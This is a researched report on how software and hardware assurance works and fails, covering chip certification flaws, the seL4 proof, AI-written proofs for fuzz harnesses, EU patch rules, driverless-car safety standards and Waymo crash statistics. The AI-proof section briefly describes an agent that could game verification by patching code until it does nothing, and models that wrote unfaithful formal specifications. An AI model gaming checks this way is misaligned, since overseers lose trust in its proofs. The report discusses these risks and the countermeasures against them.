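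The affected products include YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware older than 5.7.0 and YubiHSM 2 devices with firmware older than 2.4.0, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) adds the iShield Key 1 before version 3.35.0 and rates the severity at 4.9 out of 10, because an attacker must possess the key and have special equipment and rare skills. NinjaLab also found the flaw in newer Infineon chips, including some that protect the start-up of personal computers.

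The vulnerable code had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. All of these evaluations were at AVA_VAN 4 or 5, and there were also just under 30 updates to existing certificates, according to a passage from NinjaLab's report that a reader quoted in the comments at Schneier (2024), a security blog. Roche's *EUCLEAK* reproduces an Infineon brochure that advertised the chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

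The low severity score understates this failure. AVA_VAN 5 describes a patient expert with costly equipment and the device on a laboratory bench, so the attack was in scope. Evaluators at these levels can also inspect the maker's source code, whereas NinjaLab had to work out the design from outside, using a more open product with a similar chip.

Eighty evaluations probably gave far fewer than eighty independent chances to find the flaw. When a maker changes a certified chip, or builds a card on it, the laboratory normally reuses the earlier results and concentrates on what is new, so old code that passed once may get little further attention. There is even less reason to treat evaluators who share training, methods and earlier reports as independent than Knight and Leveson's programmers, who worked separately.

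The two flaws also show the drawback of a product that never changes. Estonians could update their cards over the internet. Yubico does not allow firmware updates on a YubiKey, which stops attackers from installing a false version. An old YubiKey therefore still has the flaw it had when Yubico tested and sold it, and its owner can remove the flaw only by replacing the key.

### Certificates compared with later vulnerabilities

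Two famous flaws are too few to show how well certification works in general, so the sec-certs project, also at Masaryk University, tried to find out by matching Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the project's researchers had helped to discover ROCA. The project's program compared the names and versions of certified products with those in the database, and 89 per cent of the matches in a sample checked by hand were right.

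Of 5,356 current and expired certificates, 362, or about 7 per cent, belonged to a product with at least one recorded vulnerability. However, the program found only 684 of the products in the database, and 53 per cent of those had a recorded vulnerability. The 53 per cent figure is probably too high an estimate for all certified products, because a product often enters the database when somebody reports a flaw in it. The 7 per cent figure is almost certainly too low. For example, the database led to only 16 certified smartcards with ROCA, although more than a hundred certificates refer to the two vulnerable chips.

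About 59 per cent of the matched vulnerabilities became public after certification. The most common kinds were buffer overflows (writing past the end of a reserved area of memory) and failures to check input, much as in uncertified open-source software.

Janovsky and colleagues then left out the smartcards and tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities was practically zero, at −0.02. For average severity it was −0.28, and for the vulnerability analysis alone −0.34. The researchers call these relationships strong, though most statisticians would call them modest. The evaluations may also not be the cause, since makers tend to seek high levels for small, specialised products, which may have less serious flaws whether or not anyone evaluates them.

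The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates for products with a newly disclosed vulnerability. These updates let a maker change a certified product without a full evaluation. One maker left the vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several makers argued that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, and gave their reasons in a document that the public cannot see.

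### What the seL4 proof covers

A proof can cover cases that no evaluator thought to try. The best-known example for a working system is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof a research group in Australia completed in 2009. A kernel has full control of the computer and keeps other programs out of each other's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could into ordinary programs outside it, which left about 8,700 lines of C code in the kernel.

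The researchers proved functional correctness: for every input, the C code does what its specification allows. They wrote the specification as a mathematical description of the kernel's state and of how each request may change it. They then defined a relation R that pairs each state of the C program with the states of the specification that it represents, and proved this:

If R(c, a) holds and the code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ such that R(c′, a′) holds.

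So if R holds when the kernel starts, it holds after any number of steps. A buffer overflow would be a step of the code with no counterpart in the specification, so the proof rules it out, along with crashes and endless loops. A separate program, the proof checker, confirmed every step of the proof.

This is much stronger than anything testing can show. Nobody has to run the kernel for billions of hours or decide whether the tests resemble real use. A proof would have caught the misplaced brackets in the spoiler logic, which level A testing can miss, but not a condition missing from both the code and the specification.

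The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. The proof goes beyond the requirements of Common Criteria, whose highest levels require a formal treatment of the design but no proof about the code.

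The proof depends on a list of assumptions, which its developers published:

- The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe.
- The compiler translates the C code correctly. Later work removed this assumption for some processors by checking the compiled program.
- The short sections in assembly language, which include the handling of caches and address translation, are correct.
- The boot code leaves the machine in the starting state that the proof requires.
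- No device writes to memory behind the kernel's back.

The specification in the basic result also omits how long each step takes and describes only which states may follow which. The proof therefore cannot rule out timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from small delays. The researchers later proved that seL4 stops information from flowing between programs through memory, but they had to leave timing out of that result too. In January 2018, other researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that expose protected data through the timing of the cache. The theorems about seL4 remained correct but offered no protection against attacks that use these flaws.

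The same gap would have left EUCLEAK undetected. Infineon's inversion routine always returned the right answer, but its running time varied, so a proof like seL4's for the signature code would have succeeded despite the flaw. A proof that the key generator always produces two primes of the right size would also have succeeded despite ROCA, unless the specification stated how unpredictable the choice of primes must be. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a program's timing does not depend on its secrets, but a developer has to know that timing matters before using them.

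An evaluator may notice something that nobody listed in advance, which a proof checker cannot do. But the proof covers everything within its model, and its users can read what the model leaves out. The 80 evaluations provided no list of what they left out, because the laboratories had considered timing attacks and still missed one.

### Proofs written by AI

Proving 8,700 lines of code took twenty person-years, and for years that much labor made proof too expensive for nearly all software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the AI model Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

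The project started from tests that already existed. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for it to crash. Developers write a "harness" for this purpose, a short program that takes in random bytes and passes them to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program, adding checks that turn any invalid memory access into a crash.
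2. Software joins this program to Theorem's mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the language of Rocq, a proof checker.
4. Rocq's small core program accepts or rejects the proof.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new theorem for the patched version. An agent could cheat by patching a program until it does nothing and therefore cannot crash. The project penalised patches, rewarded proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and kept every patch for audit.

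The result covers 239 harnesses. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, however the modelled Linux responds and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses also check a higher-level property, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and their proofs cover that too. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs, some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

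None of this requires trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. How the agent worked makes no difference here, though it would for shutdown logic that an agent wrote for a pressure vessel.

The twenty person-years and the few weeks are not directly comparable, however, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what it should, while most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. The new proofs also assume a narrow model of the machine, with one thread, a fixed amount of memory, no shared libraries and a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them differently.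 Leip's team has since published a first proof for a complete x86 program. It assumes, among other things, the exact processor in the team's test machine, and it allows the program to crash while starting up.

If Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, which users do not have until the maintainers adopt the change. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, so outsiders can recheck about a quarter of the 123.

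### Who checks that the theorem is the right one

In Anthropic's project, the property comes from the fuzzing harness that the library's developers wrote, so nobody has to write it by hand or trust an AI-written specification. But the developers wrote the harness to make fuzzing efficient, not to define what "correct" means.

Lim and colleagues, fuzzing researchers in Singapore, built an example of what this can miss. A small library lets a program open a stream of data and read it in pieces. If a program asks for more data than remains, the library should shorten the request, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. On a 64-byte stream, a first read of 40 bytes is fine. The library also allows a second read of 40 bytes because 40 is less than 64, but only 24 bytes remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes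 it. The theorem about the harness is true and its proof is valid, but an ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

They then examined 29 of the libraries with public proofs. On average, the harnesses call 22 per cent of the functions that a library offers to other programs, and in one networking library they call less than 1 per cent. This somewhat overstates the gap, since a single call to "parse this file" can run much of a library's code. Their alternative, a harness that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls, reaches 89 per cent. Nobody has proved these new harnesses correct yet, which would be much harder because a proof has to cover sequences of any length. The group has released the harnesses as a challenge.

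AI agents wrote the new harnesses, and people then compared each one with the library's documentation. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large for anyone to review properly. Checking the specification is the one step a proof checker cannot do, and it is already too much work for people to do for some of the software that most needs it.

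The check matters even more if an AI model also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence on how such specifications go wrong. In one benchmark, models described real distributed systems in a formal language with almost perfect grammar, but the descriptions matched the code only about 46 per cent of the time. In another study, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements compiled, but 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. One model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. The false claim then became provable, because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from an impossible premise.

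Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples come from other groups' research. People can keep control of this step if they are willing to put in the effort. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about a decompression library over 1,595 sessions, while humans approved every change to the models and specifications.

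An experiment from spring 2026 suggests how much this kind of proof achieves. Ten AI agents had written a compression library, lean-zip, and proved in the Lean proof language that decompression reverses compression for any data under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tried to break the library with 105 million fuzz tests. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified code that reads archive headers, and that Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on, contained a buffer overflow. This is very good evidence for proof, because both bugs were in code that the theorems did not cover.

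Even a perfect proof that a program never crashes would miss some faults. A login page that accepts the wrong password does not crash, and neither did chips with the ROCA or EUCLEAK flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) concerns faults like these, in which software breaks a rule its developers never wrote down. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs because they check for crashes.

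### Patches under EUCC and the Cyber Resilience Act

A certificate covers one version, so a patch creates a product that nobody has certified. A hospital or ministry that is allowed to use only certified products then has to choose between keeping the certified version and installing the patch. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, several products with certificates from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had to go through certification again after the EUCLEAK vulnerability, because they met the criteria only with updated software.

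The European Union has tried to soften this choice. Its own scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It is voluntary and uses Common Criteria, with two levels: "substantial" for AVA_VAN 1 and 2, and "high" for 3 to 5. A maker can have its procedure for issuing patches evaluated along with the product, and may then release patches under that procedure in three situations:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the maker reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
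- If the patch is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body issues a new version of the certificate. (Medical regulators have a similar arrangement.)
- If the patch closes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the maker may distribute it while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product.

In the last case, customers run code that no evaluator has finished checking. This trade-off is sensible when attackers already know about the flaw, but for those weeks customers rely on the maker's procedure instead of an evaluation of the product.

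The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, requires makers to fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, so failing to issue a patch can break the law. Most of the act's duties apply from December 2027 and cover nearly everything with software in it, from door locks to operating systems. A security update that reduces risk without changing what the product is for does not normally count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

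The first standard for the act appeared on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). EN 40000-1-2, "Principles for cyber resilience" (IBF Solutions, 2026), sets out how a maker of any kind of product should manage security from design to the end of support. The draft expressly leaves out activities for particular product categories (iTeh Standards, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, 2025), so a maker can follow it in full without anybody having attacked the door lock. More than 30 further standards are in preparation, including one on handling vulnerabilities, which will matter more for patches.

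Machine-checked proofs have the same problem with patches, since a theorem about one version does not apply to the next. For seL4, engineers have to repair the proof by hand whenever they change the verified code. In Anthropic's project, a patch means stating a new theorem and running the agent again, which takes computing time. If that time falls enough, a maker could ship a new proof with every update, at least for the properties that someone has written down.

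## Automated driving on open roads

Makers of aircraft software and security chips can describe most of the conditions their products will encounter. This is harder for a car on a city street, which also encounters toddlers, roadworks and people who ignore traffic lights. The car industry has responded by adding standards for causes of harm that earlier ones left out. ISO 26262 (2011) covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough to be safe. UL 4600 (2020) requires a safety case for an entire driverless vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers components that contain AI.

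Robotaxis need all four. They are "Level 4" vehicles, which drive without human supervision but only in stated conditions. One of their most basic tasks is to detect pedestrians.

### ISO 26262 and the driver who can brake

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how easily the driver or other people can avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same result, with a total of 10 meaning ASIL D, the strictest, 9 meaning C, 8 meaning B and 7 meaning A.

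Suppose an emergency braking system fails to brake for a pedestrian in town, and engineers rate this S3 and E4. If a driver is watching the road and at least 99 per cent of drivers would brake in time, controllability is C1 and the total is 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the same fault is rated ASIL D. The ASIL determines the limit on random hardware failures (10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D) and the recommended software techniques, as in IEC 61508.

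The ISO 26262 risk rating assumes that the driver's reactions are known, much as Boeing assumed it knew how pilots would react. The standard also assumes that somebody can say what each part should do, because it defines a malfunction as a departure from intended behaviour. If the camera and computer work perfectly but the software mistakes a woman carrying a mattress for a parked van, the standard does not count the error as a malfunction.

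### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how the standard applies to components that learn from examples. Under ISO 26262, developers break each safety requirement down into component specifications, then check each component against its specification. For a trained pedestrian detector, the training images replace the specification, and a set of images is always incomplete.

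Better drafting would not solve this, because people recognise pedestrians without being able to state the rule they use. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections. But no known list of such rules separates every pedestrian from everything else on a street.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's human supervisor was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

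Developers now use partial substitutes for the missing specification. They require the training data to include, for example, people of all ages, at night, in rain and half hidden behind cars. They define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as city streets below 35 mph without snow. They set performance targets, such as detecting 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

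Each substitute requires knowledge of its own. Somebody has to know which differences between pedestrians affect the model's detections, and the car has to detect when it is leaving its design domain. A performance target is an average, which can hide fatal failures. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in each video frame, at ten frames a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing somebody for a whole second would be 10⁻²⁰. But the detector may miss a person in an unusual costume in every frame. The average would be the same if it always missed one pedestrian in a hundred and always detected the rest.

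### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

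*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car is driving too fast to stop. The "functional insufficiency" is that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the "triggering condition" is a pedestrian in a hidden area. Both trace back to the specification, which never mentioned that parked vehicles create hidden areas.

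The team can deal with this scenario once somebody has thought of it. ISO 21448 assumes that the search will find enough of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 dangerous situations and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles. A million-mile test would encounter about ten of them, and fixing all ten would reduce the danger by only 1 per cent.

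ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for AI components, including requirements for datasets and monitoring of the model's performance in service. For the parked cars, a dataset requirement might call for training pictures with labelled hidden areas. As Nolte and colleagues point out, the document assumes that developers have already done the safety analysis of the whole vehicle and written its requirements. It gives no specific method for turning "do not hit pedestrians" into a target for the detector. It also leaves models that keep learning on the road to other, unspecified requirements.

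### How much of the difficulty comes from machine learning

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The "Vee" is the usual engineering diagram of a project, with each design stage on the left matched to a testing stage on the right. Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and Infineon, reply that driving on open streets would break it even without machine learning.

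Nobody can foresee everything a car will meet in its lifetime, whatever technology it uses. In the example of the parked cars, programmers writing every line by hand from the same specification would have built an equally dangerous car. The authors accept that trained models add problems of their own, such as opacity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. But they want developers to analyse the car's behaviour on the road, without regard to technology, before asking what problems the AI adds.

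This position paper does not measure how much each cause contributes, but its main point fits the accidents well. Uber's software lacked a concept that any specification could have included, and MCAS contained no machine learning. However, the paper covers less about how gaps are corrected once somebody notices them. Machine learning also makes each correction harder to check. A programmer can add a rule about hidden areas, and an assessor can read it, but a team with a trained model has to retrain it and test everything again, as with the stamping-press camera that missed gloved hands.

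### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

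Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the collision from the car's records. The software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. One camera still had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not classify them as a pedestrian.

ISO 26262 barely applies here, because no part had broken. In ISO 21448's terms, a person lying under the car was a triggering condition that the developers had not dealt with. Road testing would probably not have revealed it. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that such a collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a test of a million miles would have had at most a one-in-ten chance of including one.

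Designers could have prevented the dragging without listing every possible accident or imagining this particular sequence. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. The car could have followed a similar rule by staying still after any collision with a possible person until somebody had established where that person was. Cruise's recall changed the software to keep the car stationary after a crash like this one.

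California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere. Cruise had not fully disclosed the dragging to regulators, which led to a settlement with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to shut down a driverless programme.

### How a safety case is built

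UL 4600 was written for vehicles without a driver. It requires the developer to produce a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maintenance, remote staff and behaviour after a crash, but it prescribes no road test or pass mark. It includes long lists of prompts naming hazards and mistakes that the safety case must address or justify leaving out. The standard assumes that developers and assessors will recognise a weak argument.

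A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its design domain". The authors divide this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. One might be that the car always passes parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for somebody who steps out. If the nearest gap is d metres ahead, the car takes t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy

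v × t + v² ÷ 2a ≤ d

With d = 10, t = 0.5 and a = 6, the highest speed is 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. The evidence would be brake tests, measured reaction times, and driving records showing that the car keeps to this limit. The argument also has to include its assumptions. On a wet road that halves the braking, the highest speed falls to 23 km/h. The half-second reaction time assumes that the detector recognises the person at once, so the argument still depends on how a pedestrian is specified, although this now affects one number that testers can measure.

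### The Nimrod Review and the replies to it

A safety case can look complete and still miss the main dangers. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting a known fact. When they handed it over, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open". The review concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the key dangers that this one missed.

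Haddon-Cave complained more broadly that safety cases had become bulky paperwork, written by outside contractors to satisfy a requirement and reassure the people who had ordered them. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has similarly objected that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

UL 4600 requires independent review, but review helps only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to find faults and can report them without risking their job or contract. The Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the aircraft's flawed safety case.

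Another approach is to have the authors write down what would make each claim false, which specialists call a "defeater". They then either rule out each defeater or admit it as a remaining doubt. For the parked cars, the defeaters would include a wet road, a child shorter than the bonnets, and a person already lying in the road. This counters the habit Leveson describes, but only for defeaters that somebody thinks of.

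UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements in service that show whether a claim still holds. For example, the developer might claim that the car detects a pedestrian too late to stop less than once in 100,000 miles. If the records show five such events in that distance, the claim is false, and the company knows this before anybody is hurt. Indicators are the most convincing of the three replies because they can disprove a claim the developer was sure of. However, a pedestrian whom the car never detects does not appear in its records, so the company has to learn of these failures from collisions and public complaints.

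### What Waymo's miles show

The crudest indicator is the number of crashes per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves this way. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence takes

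−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is by far the largest operator of driverless cars in the United States. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

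| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The intervals are based on Waymo's counts and assume that the human baseline is exactly right, so they leave out the largest uncertainty. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" crashes by assuming that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

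The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues took 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that were not real crashes on public roads. They then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

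The two studies agree on the direction, but their baselines can differ widely. In Phoenix, both put the human rate at about two injury crashes per million miles, after the IIHS figure is given the same correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.7 and the corrected IIHS figure is about 1.9. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland. The rate for Waymo's cars in San Francisco, 0.67, is well below both baselines. But Waymo's claim of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city depends on the higher baseline, and the lower one would give about 64 per cent.

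The IIHS sample is too small to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. It includes only one such Waymo crash, and the interval runs from 97 per cent fewer than human drivers to 69 per cent more. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians therefore comes from the company's larger dataset. Teoh and colleagues also note that the NTSB is investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

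A low death rate is even harder to demonstrate. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Counting that one fatal crash, regardless of who caused it, raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

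A local baseline is fairer. The IIHS data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so Waymo's record of none over those miles means little. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

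Critics have made this point for years. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. He also called Waymo's message about saving lives disingenuous. The fleet has since grown much faster than that estimate assumed, but Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, still answered "We Don't Know".

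That answer is too cautious for injuries. The miles now support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities. They do not support several broader claims:

- **That Waymo drives better than a careful person.** The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.
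- **That riding in a Waymo is 95 per cent safer.** In the IIHS sample, nearly half of the Waymo cars in driverless crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers.
- **That the cars are as safe elsewhere.** The comparison leaves out motorways and cities with much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.
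- **That the latest software is as safe as the record.** Waymo pools all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. More than four-fifths of the miles date from after 2024, but a release from last week has almost no record of its own.
- **That driverless cars in general are safer.** No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. For the rest, researchers can only compare which types of crash are most common, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.

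David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he also warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and they want the government to make every company report its mileage.

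### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It does not change US law unless American regulators adopt it (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale.

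Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, which is later than the "roughly one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) would suggest.

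The rules adopt much of what the industry's standards developed. Sidley, a law firm that analysed the draft global text, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Manufacturers must also define the operational design domain, run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, record data for investigators, and monitor and report how the cars perform in service. The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical limits.

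According to UN News, a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Waymo instead compares its cars with the average driver, and no crash statistics exist for competent drivers alone. Manufacturers will have to use simulated and staged scenarios to argue that their cars meet the standard, and authorities will have to decide, for example, how quickly a competent driver would have seen a pedestrian between parked cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance meant to keep such decisions consistent was still a draft when the forum voted, with a revised version due in September. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations as the beginning of a framework and warned against treating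 them as "definitive validation of this technology".

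## Neural networks in aircraft

Trained neural networks already drive cars on public roads, but aviation regulators are still deciding how to approve them in aircraft. Manufacturers want to use them for jobs that are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as examples. The main obstacle to approval is that DO-178C expects developers to trace code to requirements.

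### Why tracing fails

The program that runs a trained network can be very short. For each neuron, it multiplies every input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It then replaces any negative total with zero, a step called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Apart from the loop counters, the only decision in this code is whether a total is negative. Almost any input makes some totals negative and others positive, so one or two tests can run every statement and take every decision both ways. That satisfies even the coverage rule for level A software. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data. Engineers could replace weights that turn an aircraft away from an intruder with weights that turn it towards one, and the same tests would still achieve full coverage.

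Tracing fails for the same reason. A developer can trace the multiplication routine to a requirement, but a single weight contributes a little to nearly every output and serves no requirement of its own. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as the central gap in existing rules, since a machine develops the detailed design and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

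### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes instead to examine how the network learned. It developed this idea, called "learning assurance", in a joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on operational data it had never received.

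Suppose a camera on a taxiing aircraft has to recognise "no entry" signs. The developer would have to do roughly the following:

1. Define the conditions of use, such as which airports, in what light and at what speed.
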